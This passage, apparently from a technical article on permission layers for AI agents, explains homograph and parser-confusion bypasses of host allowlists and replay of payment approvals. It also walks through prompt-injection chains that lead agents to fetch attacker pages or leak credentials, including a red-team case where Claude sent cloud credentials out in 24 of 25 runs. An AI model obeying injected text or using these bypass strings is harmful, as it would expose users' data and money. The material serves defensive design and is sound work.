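| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three strongest models almost always followed a notice. A status tool helped much less because only GPT-5.6 Sol checked it consistently. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's interface rejected some tasks.

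No model can react to a change that comes after its last turn. Once a person approves a paused call, LangChain's approval component runs it without checking whether the facts have changed. In 23 runs where the facts changed during the pause, LangChain carried out 28 unauthorized writes. In matching runs, a check that Santos-Grueiro placed just before the tool refused all 28.

In the 18 tasks on local services, a final check at the service also stopped every unauthorized change. This was almost guaranteed, because the test judged changes by the same rule. The more useful result is that the check refused none of the writes in tasks where nothing had changed. In 11 of 12 runs of a coding test, the three strongest models responded to a refusal by publishing to a test site for which they had separate approval. In the other run, the model stopped.

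#### When another service holds the approval

The check is harder when the approval is in one service and the money in another. If the payment service asks whether the approval is still valid and then makes the refund, the employee can withdraw the approval between the two steps. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short reservation:

1. The approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation for the exact change. The reservation also specifies the version of the record to change, an expiry time and a single-use number.
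2. The service that makes the change verifies the reservation and the current version.
3. It marks the single-use number as spent and makes the change in one database transaction.

A withdrawal after step 1 has no effect until the reservation expires. A shorter reservation shortens this delay but leaves slow systems less time to finish. Santos-Grueiro tested reservations lasting from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds. The software that selects a valid justification added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds, which is too little to justify skipping the check.

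Strict version checks also cause unnecessary refusals. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the version in the other reservations obsolete. In another test, a change to a field irrelevant to the approval blocked a write. The shop should therefore tie a refund to the status of the return, not to the customer's whole record. Otherwise, a new phone number could block the refund.

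The service can check only the facts the policy lists. If the shop's policy doesn't list the return, the refund at 10:04 goes through.

### State handles without sessions

Suppose the payment server lets an agent draft a refund, add a note and submit it in separate calls. Since MCP no longer has sessions, the server identifies the draft by a state handle, such as `draft_581`, which the agent sends with each call.

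As in the earlier shopping cart example, the server should look up the draft by its handle and the user ID from the verified token. Otherwise, a hostile email containing the handle of another employee's draft could lead the agent to submit that draft.

The user ID must not come from a tool-call argument, because the model could write any ID there. The check also fails if all employees' agents connect through one service account, since every draft then belongs to the same user.

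The server has to mark the draft as submitted in the same transaction that creates the refund, because tying the handle to the user doesn't stop that user's own agent from submitting the draft twice.

### Replay in agent payments

When an agent shops on a user's behalf, the user's approval has to travel between companies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts it into signed documents called mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the sequence:

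1. An Intent Mandate states what the user wants to buy and when.
2. A Cart Mandate contains the final items, price and shipping.
3. A Payment Mandate authorizes the payment to the merchant.

In AP2, a payment protocol for AI agents, the user approves each step, and the merchant validates all the mandates before completing the purchase. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), which addresses replay in AP2, mandates are signed, tied to a key and given an expiry time. Agents can use mandates when the user is no longer present. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists reusing an authorization among the harms an attacker might seek.

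A signature and an expiry time show that a mandate is genuine and current, but not how many times someone has used it. A mandate for one pair of shoes looks just as valid the second time, so whoever accepts it has to record the first use. CapLease's records would also suit a mandate that permits several purchases, because each record includes the number of runs the user allowed. The companies involved need to share the record of use or agree on which of them keeps it. If two payment providers can accept the mandate and each keeps its own record, the user could pay for the shoes twice.

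## How can a lookalike name get past an allowlist?

A lookalike name fails an exact comparison with the approved name. So an attacker can get past the allowlist only if a person or a model adds the lookalike to the list, or if the software checks one spelling of a name and connects to another.

### From a Cyrillic letter to a DNS name

The domain name system (DNS) finds the network address for a host name. Host names in DNS use only basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so an internationalized domain name (IDN), which may contain other characters, also needs a Punycode form. Each converted part of that form begins with `xn--`. For example, `öbb.at` becomes `xn--bb-eka.at`.

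A homograph is a name that looks like another but is made of different characters. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives the example of `ebаy.com` with a Cyrillic "а". On most screens it looks the same as `ebay.com`, but the two differ in one code point, the number that Unicode assigns to a character:

| Name | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
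|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ebay` (all Latin) | U+0065 | U+0062 | U+0061 | U+0079 |
| `ebаy` (Cyrillic "а") | U+0065 | U+0062 | U+0430 | U+0079 |

When someone opens the lookalike address, the browser converts the name before it asks DNS:

1. It replaces certain variants with standard characters, such as capitals with small letters. Nothing changes here.
2. It splits the name at the dots into labels, `ebаy` and `com`. The second is already ASCII (the basic Latin character set) and stays as it is.
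3. It takes the Cyrillic letter out of the first label, which leaves `eby`, and calculates a number that records which letter is missing and where it belongs.
4. It writes this number as `7cd` and looks up `xn--eby-7cd.com`.

The number in step 3 is

(1072 − 128) × 4 + 2 = 3778.

Here 1072 is the decimal value of U+0430, the Cyrillic letter, 128 is the first code point outside ASCII, 4 is the number of places where a letter could go in `eby`, and 2 is the number of letters before the Cyrillic one. To decode the name, software divides 3778 by 4, which gives 944 with a remainder of 2. It adds 128 to 944 to recover the Cyrillic letter's code point, then inserts the letter after the first two. DNS therefore treats `xn--eby-7cd.com` and `ebay.com` as unrelated names, which can have different owners.

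The replacements in step 1 follow the UTS 46 standard, *Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing*, which Davis and Suignard (2010) designed to ease the move from one version of the IDN rules to the next. The mapping lowercases capitals and turns the wide letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones and the ideographic full stop "。" into a dot. It doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because the Cyrillic letter is a normal part of Russian or Bulgarian names.

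An allowlist that contains `ebay.com` blocks the lookalike in both its Unicode and Punycode forms. The Unicode form differs from the approved name in the third letter, and the Punycode form doesn't resemble it. ScopeGate blocked the lookalike characters in its tests for the same reason.

### How a lookalike gets onto the list

Suppose an attacker registers a lookalike of the shop's help site, `help.exаmple.com` with a Cyrillic "а", and emails the support mailbox a link to it:

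1. The support agent's model writes a call to `fetch_page` with the address from the email.
2. The permission layer finds no exact match and denies the call. It shows an employee a prompt that asks whether to allow `help.exаmple.com`.
3. The employee opens the allowlist, sees what appears to be the same name, and assumes the software has made a mistake.
4. The employee chooses "always allow", and the layer saves the lookalike as a second entry.

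After that, the exact comparison approves the attacker's site every time. The layer worked correctly at step 2, but the employee then had to compare two names that can't be told apart by eye. If the prompt had shown the Punycode form, `help.xn--exmple-4nf.com`, the employee would have had a reason to stop. The padlock in a browser wouldn't help, since an attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

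The same thing can happen when an employee adds a new supplier's site by copying its address from an email, because copying preserves the Cyrillic letter. Typing the name on a Latin keyboard produces the Latin name.

A lookalike name can also get onto the allowlist if a model writes the policy from the user's request and the user has pasted the attacker's link into that request. A check on where the name came from would then pass, because it came from the user.

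Another risk of asking a model whether two names refer to the same site is that it may miss the difference between them. If the model receives the names as text, the characters differ in its input, but it may still treat them as one familiar name. If it sees only a screenshot, the two names may be identical down to the pixel. Ordinary code avoids this uncertainty by comparing the characters directly.

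### When Chrome shows the Punycode form

Browsers have dealt with homographs for years. Chrome decides separately for each label whether to display Unicode or Punycode. Chromium lists about a dozen tests, and these four matter most for lookalikes:

- **Mixed alphabets.** Chrome shows Punycode if a label mixes Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters with one another. The label `ebаy` fails this test, so the address bar shows `xn--eby-7cd.com`.
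- **Labels that imitate another alphabet.** The label in `аррӏе.com` is entirely Cyrillic, so it passes the first test. Chrome still shows `xn--80ak6aa92e.com`, because every letter has a Latin lookalike and `.com` isn't an ending that many Cyrillic sites use.
- **Resemblance to a popular site.** Chrome shows Punycode for `googlé.com` because, without the accent, it looks like a top domain.
- **Unusual characters.** Chrome shows Punycode for labels with invisible characters, or with characters that Unicode doesn't recommend for names.

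Chrome may also block the page with a full-screen warning if the name resembles one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently spent time on.

These rules protect a small company less than a famous one. If the shop's supplier isn't among the top domains, a version of its name with an accented Latin letter passes all four tests and appears in Unicode. The full-screen warning could still be triggered by a match with the user's browsing history. But a browser agent that starts each task with a fresh profile has no history, so the warning would cover only the 500 popular domains.

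An approval prompt in an agent application has none of this protection unless its developer adds it. Neither does a tool such as `fetch_page` if it retrieves pages through a programming library instead of Chrome. So the employee in the example could see an innocent-looking name in the prompt where Chrome's address bar would have shown Punycode.

### Why a matching skeleton doesn't prove identity

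Software can detect many homographs by comparing skeletons. A skeleton is a string in which a standard representative replaces each character that resembles it. Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, the standard also known as UTS 39, define the calculation. For text that runs from left to right, it has four steps:

1. Split accented characters into a base letter and a separate accent.
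2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from Unicode's table of lookalikes.
4. Split any accented characters that step 3 introduced.

For `ebаy`, step 3 replaces the Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a". The result, `ebay`, is also the skeleton of the Latin name, so the two names are confusable under the standard.

A permission layer that converts every name to its skeleton and compares the results would let the attack through, because `ebаy.com` and `ebay.com` would count as the same host. Davis and Suignard warn against using skeletons to normalize names. A match means that a person might confuse the two names, which is a reason to refuse the new one or have someone review it.

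Names with the same skeleton can also both be legitimate:

- A company could use the Latin name `circle.com` while another uses `сігсӀе.рф`, which is Cyrillic throughout and has a Russian ending.
- In Persian, one sequence of letters means "names", and the same sequence with an invisible separator means "a letter". The two look different on the page, but step 2 removes the separator, so their skeletons match.
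- The digit 1 and the small letter "l" have the same representative. If account identifiers could end in either, `acct_MERCHANT_001` and `acct_MERCHANT_00l` would be two accounts with one skeleton.

When the agent makes a call, the layer should allow only exact matches to approved names and deny names that match only by skeleton. A skeleton match is still useful as an alert, because a near-copy of an approved name is more suspicious than an unknown one.

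Skeletons are more useful when someone adds an entry. The layer can compare the new name's skeleton with the skeleton of every name on the list and hold the new name for review if any match. In the earlier example, this check would have shown the employee that the "same" name was a different one. Davis and Suignard suggest a "soft no" for name registration, where the applicant has to appeal with more information. This would suit an allowlist too.

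The comparison misses some lookalikes. It can't recognise a copy of a name that isn't on the list, such as the name of the shop's new supplier. It also keeps accents, so `éxample` and `example` have different skeletons, and Chrome has to remove the accents separately. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo counts 6,565 characters in Unicode's table and points out gaps in it. Some characters also look alike only in certain fonts.

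The table can also disagree with other Unicode rules. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* compares it with NFKC, a common way to replace variant characters with standard ones. NFKC turns "ſ", an old form of "s", into "s", but the lookalike table pairs it with "f", which it resembles. A reviewer could read one letter while the software connects to a name with the other. The layer should therefore convert the name first, then show the reviewer the result.

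The table also changes between Unicode versions, so a layer that stores skeletons has to recalculate them after an update. Otherwise, it may compare values from two versions of the table.

### The cost to names in other alphabets

A permission layer could avoid most homographs by refusing every host name that isn't plain ASCII. This has no drawback for a shop whose suppliers all have ASCII names, but in a product with customers around the world it would block legitimate sites with names in Russian, Arabic, Hindi and many other languages, and even `öbb.at`.

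Less drastic rules also affect legitimate names. According to Davis and Suignard, a simple test for lookalikes in another alphabet flags many genuine Latin and Cyrillic names. Chromium's developers say that showing Punycode or warnings for too many addresses would make the web harder to use. Showing only Punycode would keep people from mistaking a lookalike for the real name, but a Russian-speaking employee who can read `сігсӀе.рф` would have no easy way to tell from a string of ASCII characters whether it is the right company.

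An allowlist can handle internationalized domain names (IDNs) better than a browser, which has to judge any address a user might open. The shop's list rarely changes, so a legitimate IDN needs only one review. The layer can then store the Punycode form for comparison and show the employee both spellings. After that, calls to the site go through without a warning.

Domain registries could prevent many homographs by refusing to register them. Some restrict which characters a name may contain, but many don't, according to Chromium.

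### One name in the check, another in the connection

A permission layer often converts a name before comparing it, for instance so that `Help.Example.com` matches `help.example.com`. If the code that makes the connection uses different conversion rules, it can interpret the name as a different host from the one the permission layer checked.

RustSec's *idna accepts Punycode labels that do not produce any non-ASCII when decoded* describes such a flaw in a library for the programming language Rust. Software normally has no reason to write an ASCII name in Punycode. But versions of the library up to 0.5.0 accepted `xn--example-.org` and decoded it to `example.org`. If the shop's permission layer used this library, the flaw could defeat its allowlist like this:

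1. A hostile email leads the model to call `fetch_page` with the host `help.xn--example-.com`.
2. The layer uses the library to convert the host and gets `help.example.com`.
3. The converted name is on the allowlist, so the layer allows the call.
4. The layer passes the original address to a web client that uses another library. The client looks up `help.xn--example-.com`.
5. If the attacker controls that name in DNS, the agent reads the attacker's page.

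The two names look quite different to a person, but the attack doesn't require anyone to confuse them. It is difficult because the client must accept an invalid name for lookup and the attacker must already have got that name into DNS. Version 1.0.0 of the library fixes the flaw. According to the advisory, as reproduced by DepScope, a service that tracks vulnerable software packages, the library had followed UTS 46 literally and the mistake was in the standard itself. A later revision of UTS 46 corrects it.

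The conversion can also happen after the check. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-13676* describes a flaw in fast-uri, a JavaScript library that splits web addresses into their parts. The library tried to convert Unicode host names to ASCII but called a function that didn't exist where it looked for it. It discarded the error and returned the name unconverted.

Suppose an agent may open any public web page but not `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself. An attacker writes this address with ideographic full stops instead of dots. A check based on fast-uri doesn't find this string on its blocklist, so it allows the request. The software that makes the request then converts the full stops to dots and connects to the forbidden address.

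The first fix didn't cover addresses written without `http:` or `https:` at the start. OSV's *fast-uri vulnerable to host confusion via skipped IDN canonicalization on scheme-relative references* (2026) lists 2.4.5, 3.1.6 and 4.1.3 as a second set of fixed versions. In these versions, the function that had missed such addresses rejects any host name it can't convert.

File names can cause the same problem. GitLab describes a flaw in Deno, a program that runs JavaScript with restricted permissions. On macOS, a script could get around a rule against reading `passwörter.txt` by writing the "ö" as an "o" followed by a separate accent. Deno treated this as a different name, but the operating system opened the same file. OSV's *JLSEC-2026-655* (2026) points out that rules permitting access to particular files were not vulnerable, because an unfamiliar spelling didn't match them. Deno now converts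 both names to a common form before applying a rule that denies access.

| Flaw | What the check compared | What the software then used | List that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust library | The converted name | The original name | Allowlist |
| fast-uri | The original name | The converted name | Blocklist |
| Deno on macOS | The original spelling | The file that either spelling refers to | Blocklist |

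An allowlist lets a lookalike name through when the check converts it to the same text as an allowed name. A blocklist misses a blocked name when an alternative spelling is converted to that name only after the check. An allowlist that compares the original characters exactly would have refused the disguised addresses in the first two rows. It would also refuse harmless variants such as `Help.Example.com`, which is why developers convert names before comparing them.

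### Names of tools, servers and agents

Lookalikes also affect tool names, which the permission layer compares with its list in the same way. A newly connected server could offer a tool called `issue_refund` with a Cyrillic "е" in "refund". An exact comparison would reject it, but an employee reviewing the new server's tools could approve it by mistake.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that tool names contain only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. This guidance goes back to SEP-986, *Specify format for tool names*, an accepted proposal that also permitted slashes and allowed up to 64 characters. The November 2025 specification leaves out slashes and allows up to 128 characters.

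The rule would exclude the Cyrillic letter, but it is only a recommendation. MCP's Python developer kit has a function that checks whether a name conforms and returns a list of warnings, as documented in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*. A permission layer can be stricter and refuse to register any tool whose name breaks the rule. This causes much less trouble than refusing IDNs, because tool names are meant for software and developers can give the tool a readable title in any language.

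ASCII names can still resemble each other. `issue_refund` and `issue-refund` are different valid names. Tool names are case-sensitive, so `Issue_Refund` and `issue_refund` are different too. A final digit "1" can also look like a final letter "l". Comparing skeletons would detect the "1" and "l" pair but not the other two, so a reviewer also needs a warning about names that differ only in capitals or punctuation.

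Renaming can make two tool names identical. In the forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, developers report that OpenAI's interface rejects dots and names longer than 64 characters, although MCP allows both. An application that replaces dots with underscores would turn `refunds.issue` into `refunds_issue`, which another tool may already use. Shortening long names can also create duplicates when the names differ only at the end. The application should check for duplicates after renaming, and the permission layer should apply its rules to the original tool and server.

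MCP's character rule applies to a tool's `name` but not to its optional `title`, which is meant for display. A malicious server can therefore give a tool a valid, unremarkable name and a title copied from a trusted tool. An approval prompt should show the name and the server's address along with the title.

A server or an agent can choose a misleading display name too. SANS Internet Storm Center notes that users can impersonate each other more easily on platforms that allow all Unicode characters in usernames, and that this has often happened on the social network X. In a company with many agents, an employee could mistake a new agent for the existing `refund-agent`. The permission layer should identify agents by a credential it can verify, and servers by their exact address. If the address is an IDN, the prompt also has to show its Punycode form.

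Even a name with no unusual characters can suggest the wrong owner. Morrison's *draft-morrison-mcp-tool-surface-names-registry* proposes a public registry for MCP tool names and lists "vendor-prefix squatting" among the risks, where someone registers tools under a prefix that people associate with a well-known company. Comparing characters can't detect this, so the registry would have to verify who owns the prefix.

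### Do agents notice that a page or button is wrong?

Two studies from 2026 tested related failures, but neither reports a test of lookalike addresses.

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether web agents would enter private data on a false login page. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that presented logging in as necessary, with both a login link and a close button. The 1,175 tasks were ordinary, such as finding or comparing information, and each agent's instructions included made-up personal data.

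With the browser-use framework, agents clicked the false login link in 93% of runs and entered private data in 86%, averaged over four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2). Each page deceived each model at least once in nine attempts. With GPT-4o in three agent frameworks, the average attack success rate was 79%. Defences such as extra instructions reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

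All four models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better. Guo and colleagues hosted the copied pages and the login pages on a local test system. The results therefore show that a plausible page can get an agent to log in, but not whether the agent would detect a wrong letter in the address or whether a correct-looking address would make it less careful.

A password manager stores the domain with each password and doesn't fill the password in on any other domain, however convincing the page looks. The agents in the test had the data in their instructions, so no software checked the site's address before they typed the data in. A host allowlist could have kept the agents from opening the copies, unless someone had added the attacker's address to it.

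*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking at coordinates. An agent may click a different button from the one it intended because it misreads the screen, the screen changes before the click, or an attacker has altered the screenshot.

In a demonstration on a security dashboard, a script swapped the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", in the screenshot that the model would receive. The script then clicked where "Acknowledge Alert" appeared to be, and the dialog for resetting credentials opened. No model took part, so the demonstration shows what would happen if a model trusted the altered image, but not how often models do.

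One defence checks each click outside the agent. One classifier examines the image around the click, and another examines the agent's stated reason. In a test with 260 real screenshots, a combination of the two blocked 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. To detect swapped buttons, the check needs its own screenshot, taken directly from the display.

In 20 scenarios where dangerous and harmless actions used identical grey buttons, the image classifier blocked none of the dangerous clicks, while the text classifier blocked them all. A homograph causes the same problem for any check based on appearance. For an address, software can avoid the problem by reading the characters from the browser instead of the screen.

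### Has a homograph passed an agent's allowlist?

There appears to be no published incident in which an IDN homograph passed an AI agent's allowlist. GCVE's *Insufficient Visual Distinction of Homoglyphs Presented to User* lists nine vulnerabilities involving lookalike characters. Recent entries include misleading links in the web framework Symfony and a flaw in base-x, a library used for cryptocurrency addresses. The base-x flaw let lookalike characters pass validation, so a user could send money to the wrong address. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, which didn't involve an agent.

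The closest case in an agent product involved a blocklist rather than an allowlist. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-53859*, versions of OpenClaw before 2026.5.26 could connect to a blocked host if an ordinary dot was added to the end of its name.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. If an employee approves a lookalike, the software works as designed, so there may be no vulnerability to report. Someone reading the shop's logs might also miss the attack, because the attacker's host name would look like the genuine one if the log displays names in Unicode.

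## How should a permission layer compare host names?

A permission layer should extract the host that the network client will contact and compare it, label by label, with the hosts on its list. Claude Code compared only the beginning of a name, and Browser Use compared a part of the address that wasn't the host, so both agent products could approve an attacker's address made entirely of ordinary letters. The layer should also repeat the comparison after every redirect, but a match still doesn't show whose account at that host will receive the data.

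### Which part of an address is the host

Suppose the shop's support agent calls `fetch_page` with this address:

`https://sam:secret@help.example.com:443/returns?order=1182`

The host is `help.example.com`. The text before the `@` is a user name and password, which addresses rarely contain. The number after the host is the port, and everything from the next slash onwards identifies the page the server should return.

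The right end of a host name determines who controls it. Whoever registers `example.com` controls every name that ends in `.example.com` and can create new ones. The left side does not identify the owner, because the owner of `attacker.test` can create `help.example.com.attacker.test` without permission from the owner of `example.com`.

### A prefix match in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called WebFetch that retrieves web pages. It could fetch pages from some trusted domains, such as `docs.python.org` and `modelcontextprotocol.io`, without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 1.0.111 recognised these domains with `startsWith()`, a function that tests whether one piece of text begins with another. In simplified form, the test was:

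```
host.startsWith("modelcontextprotocol.io")
```

The name `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` passes this test, although it belongs to the owner of `example.com`. The extra text doesn't have to begin with a dot. If the shop's layer used the same test, `help.example.community` would match `help.example.com`, and `.community` is a real domain ending.

An attacker could have used such a name to steal data. Text injected into a file might lead the agent to request a page from the attacker's host, with part of the user's source code in the URL. The request would go out without a permission prompt, and the attacker's server would receive the code no matter how it responded.

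The flaw scores 7.1 out of 10, or "High", under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111, and users with automatic updates already had the fix when OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) appeared on 3 February 2026. The advisory doesn't describe the comparison that replaced `startsWith()`.

### A user name mistaken for a host in Browser Use

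Browser Use, the framework behind the agents in Hossen's consent tests, lets a developer restrict an agent to a list called `allowed_domains`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026) reproduces the faulty check from versions before 0.1.45. These two lines caused the problem:

```
domain = parsed_url.netloc.lower()
domain = domain.split(':')[0]
```

In Python, `netloc` is everything between `https://` and the next slash, including any user name and password. The second line was meant to remove a port number, so it kept only the text before the first colon. With the address `https://help.example.com:x@attacker.test/`, the check would go like this:

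1. The first line produces `help.example.com:x@attacker.test`.
2. The second line cuts this at the colon, which leaves `help.example.com`.
3. That name is on the list, so the check allows the address.
4. The browser treats `help.example.com` as a user name and `x` as a password, and connects to `attacker.test`.

Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found the flaw by reading the source code. In their demonstration, the real host was `localhost`, so an agent could reach services on its own machine that outsiders can't contact.

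Published severity ratings for this flaw differ widely, although all use CVSS version 3.1. OSV lists 9.3 ("Critical"). GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) lists 4.0 ("Medium"), a score that Enginsight's *CVE-2025-47241* attributes to MITRE, which runs the CVE numbering system. The higher score is based on an easy attack that can expose a lot of confidential data, while the lower one is based on a difficult attack that exposes none. The lower score seems hard to justify for an agent that can open and read an internal page, though the actual damage depends on what the agent's machine can reach.

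The repair, in *fix security issue with url parsing* (pirate, 2025), makes the check use only the actual host name. It adds a test of four disguised addresses. Judging by the old code, the earlier check would have accepted only the one with an ordinary colon after the false host, so the other three mainly protect against future mistakes. Browser Use still accepts an address containing a user name and password if the real host is on the list.

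The last part of the old check used a sound rule but applied it to the wrong text. The rule accepted a name that equalled an entry in the list or ended in a dot followed by the entry. The function also allowed every address if the list was empty, a weakness that isn't covered in the advisory. A permission layer should allow no addresses in that case.

### What four comparisons decide

Suppose the shop's list contains only `help.example.com`. In the table, the prefix, suffix and substring comparisons use all the text between `https://` and the next slash. The exact comparison extracts the host first.

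| Text after `https://` | Who controls the host | Prefix | Suffix | Substring | Exact host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `eu.help.example.com` | The owner of `example.com` | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| `help.example.com.attacker.test` | The attacker | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| `help.exаmple.com`, with a Cyrillic "а" | The attacker | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| `help.example.com:x@attacker.test` | The attacker | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |

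A substring comparison, which looks for the approved name anywhere in the text, allows everything except the lookalike.

The suffix comparison works well here only because of the entry on the list. If the entry were `example.com`, a plain suffix comparison would also allow `badexample.com`, which anyone could register. Applying the comparison to the whole address would be even worse, because an attacker could put the approved name at the end of the path.

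The exact comparison also denies the subdomain. That is correct if the shop meant to approve only one host, but inconvenient if it meant to approve the whole help site and its regional versions.

### The comparison in order

A permission layer can avoid these mistakes by checking each address as follows:

1. Parse the address with the same parser that the network client uses, and deny it if parsing fails.
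2. Deny any address that contains a user name or password, or that doesn't use HTTPS.
3. Convert the host to its Punycode form, put it in small letters and remove a final dot.
4. Split the host at the dots and compare whole labels with those of each entry, starting from the right.
5. Allow extra labels on the left only if the matching entry explicitly includes subdomains.
6. Give the client the address that passed the check, not the original text.

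For `https://Help.Example.com./returns`, step 3 gives `help.example.com`, and all three labels match the shop's entry. The comparison fails for `help.example.com.attacker.test` because its rightmost label is `test`, not `com`.

A shared parser matters because two parsers can find different hosts in the same text, as in the flaws in the Rust library and fast-uri. An agent that checks addresses in Python but opens them in a browser can't easily share a parser. Its permission layer can instead build a new, plain address from the parts it has checked and pass that to the browser, which makes it less likely that the browser will find a different host.

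Refusing URLs with embedded credentials is stricter than Browser Use's fix. The rule protects people who read `help.example.com:x@attacker.test` in an approval prompt or a log and may mistake `help.example.com` for the host, as the old code did. It isn't needed for correct parsing, since a correct parser finds the right host with or without a user name. If a site needs a password, the tool can supply it separately, which also keeps it out of the model's text.

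**The final dot** matters because DNS treats `help.example.com` and `help.example.com.` as the same host. GitLab's *GMS-2023-1894* (2023) describes how adding the dot bypassed a blocklist in the Python library SafeURL, much like the later flaw in OpenClaw. Failing to account for the dot is safer in an allowlist, where it blocks a legitimate address.

#### A rule for subdomains

An entry that doesn't cover subdomains matches a host if both have the same labels in the same order. If the entry covers subdomains, only the host's last *n* labels must match, where *n* is the number of labels in the entry. The comparison uses whole labels, so an entry for `example.com` doesn't match `badexample.com`, whose second label from the right is `badexample`.

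Products interpret the same allowlist entry differently. In Browser Use's *Safety*, a page in its cloud documentation, `example.com` matches only that host, and `*.example.com` adds the subdomains. Browserbase's *Allowed domains* describes a competing browser service in which `example.com` covers every subdomain. A plain name also covers subdomains in a separate Browser Use setting, which lists the sites where an agent may type a stored password. A developer who copies a list from one of these settings to another could permit many more hosts without seeing an error.

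The safest default is one host per entry. An entry that covers subdomains makes sense only if a single organization controls all of them. On a shared domain such as `workers.dev`, it would approve hosts run by strangers. A company's own domain can have a similar problem if an old subdomain still points to a hosting account the company has given up, because someone else may be able to claim that account.

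Subdomain rules shouldn't apply to IP addresses. The network part of an IP address is on the left, so two addresses with the same ending may belong to unrelated networks. Google's *Enterprise policy URL pattern format*, which covers URL lists for managed Chrome browsers, treats a subdomain wildcard before `127.0.0.1` as invalid.

### Checking every redirect again

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. If the permission layer checks only the first address, a redirect from an approved host can send the agent to any address. The attacker doesn't need to control the approved host if it has an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link specifies. OAuth solves a related problem with authorization codes by requiring redirect addresses to match exactly.

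When an agent follows a redirect, the permission layer needs to check the new request's headers as well as its destination. In AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, the platform's own code followed redirects by making a new request to each new location. OSV's *CVE-2025-31491* explains that versions before 0.6.1 sent protected headers and cookies with that request, even to a different host. For example, AutoGPT's GitHub tools attach a credential to their requests. If GitHub had an open redirect and an attacker could get the agent to use it, the attacker's server would receive the credential. The advisory's example redirect is made up, so it doesn't show that GitHub was vulnerable.

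Model Context Protocol advises developers to consider turning off automatic redirects and validating each redirect. The permission layer would then run the whole procedure on every new address, and remove cookies and authorization headers whenever the host changes. A limit on redirects keeps a hostile server from redirecting the agent indefinitely.

Browsers are harder to restrict because a page can contact other hosts without a redirect. It can load images, scripts and embedded pages, and an image's address can carry data as well as a page's address can. Browserbase checks only navigation of the main page, so its list keeps an agent on approved sites but doesn't control everything those sites load.

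### Checking the address when connecting

After a host name passes the permission check, the client looks up its network address in DNS. That address can change between the check and the connection. In DNS rebinding, an attacker changes it so that a name that pointed to a public server during the check points to an internal one when the client connects.

AutoGPT had this flaw too. It allowed requests to public hosts but refused any name that led to a local address. As described in NVD's *CVE-2025-31490*, an attacker with their own domain could get past the check in versions before 0.6.1:

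1. AutoGPT looks up the attacker's host, and the attacker's DNS server returns an ordinary public address.
2. The answer includes a storage time of zero seconds, so AutoGPT's machine doesn't keep it.
3. The address is public, so the check passes.
4. The code that makes the request looks up the same host again.
5. This time the DNS server returns an internal address, and AutoGPT connects to it.

To prevent this, the software should look up the name once, check every address in the answer, and connect only to an address it has checked. It should still use the host name to verify the server's certificate. If the connection fails and the client looks up the name again, the software has to repeat the check.

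The software should refuse addresses that belong to private networks, to the machine itself or to a cloud provider's internal services. On several large clouds, `169.254.169.254` leads to a service that can provide the machine's credentials. The Model Context Protocol guidance on addresses that clients fetch during login also warns against writing custom code to recognise such addresses. Attackers can write them in octal or hexadecimal, or embed them in IPv6 addresses, and custom parsers often miss these forms.

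The shop is less exposed than AutoGPT was. Its list contains one host, so an attacker would first have to change the DNS records of `help.example.com`. Requiring HTTPS also helps, because an internal server normally has no valid certificate for that name, and the client disconnects before sending its request. Checking the network address still adds protection for little effort, especially if the list includes subdomains or hosts that other companies run.

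### What an egress proxy adds

These checks protect only the tools that use them. If the support agent can also run shell commands, injected text can lead it to contact the attacker's server with a command instead of calling `fetch_page`. An egress proxy, a program that forwards outgoing traffic only to permitted destinations, closes this gap when network rules block all connections that bypass it.

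The proxy also simplifies the earlier checks. It looks up the host and makes the connection itself, so it can check the same address it connects to. When a client follows a redirect to another host, the proxy receives a new request and compares the new name with its list. The Model Context Protocol documentation suggests that clients running on servers use an existing proxy, such as Stripe's Smokescreen.

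Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an attack that few other defences would have stopped. In an internal exercise that February, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not have detected the attack. A proxy would have blocked the destination regardless of who asked, and limits on which files the agent can read would also have protected the credentials.

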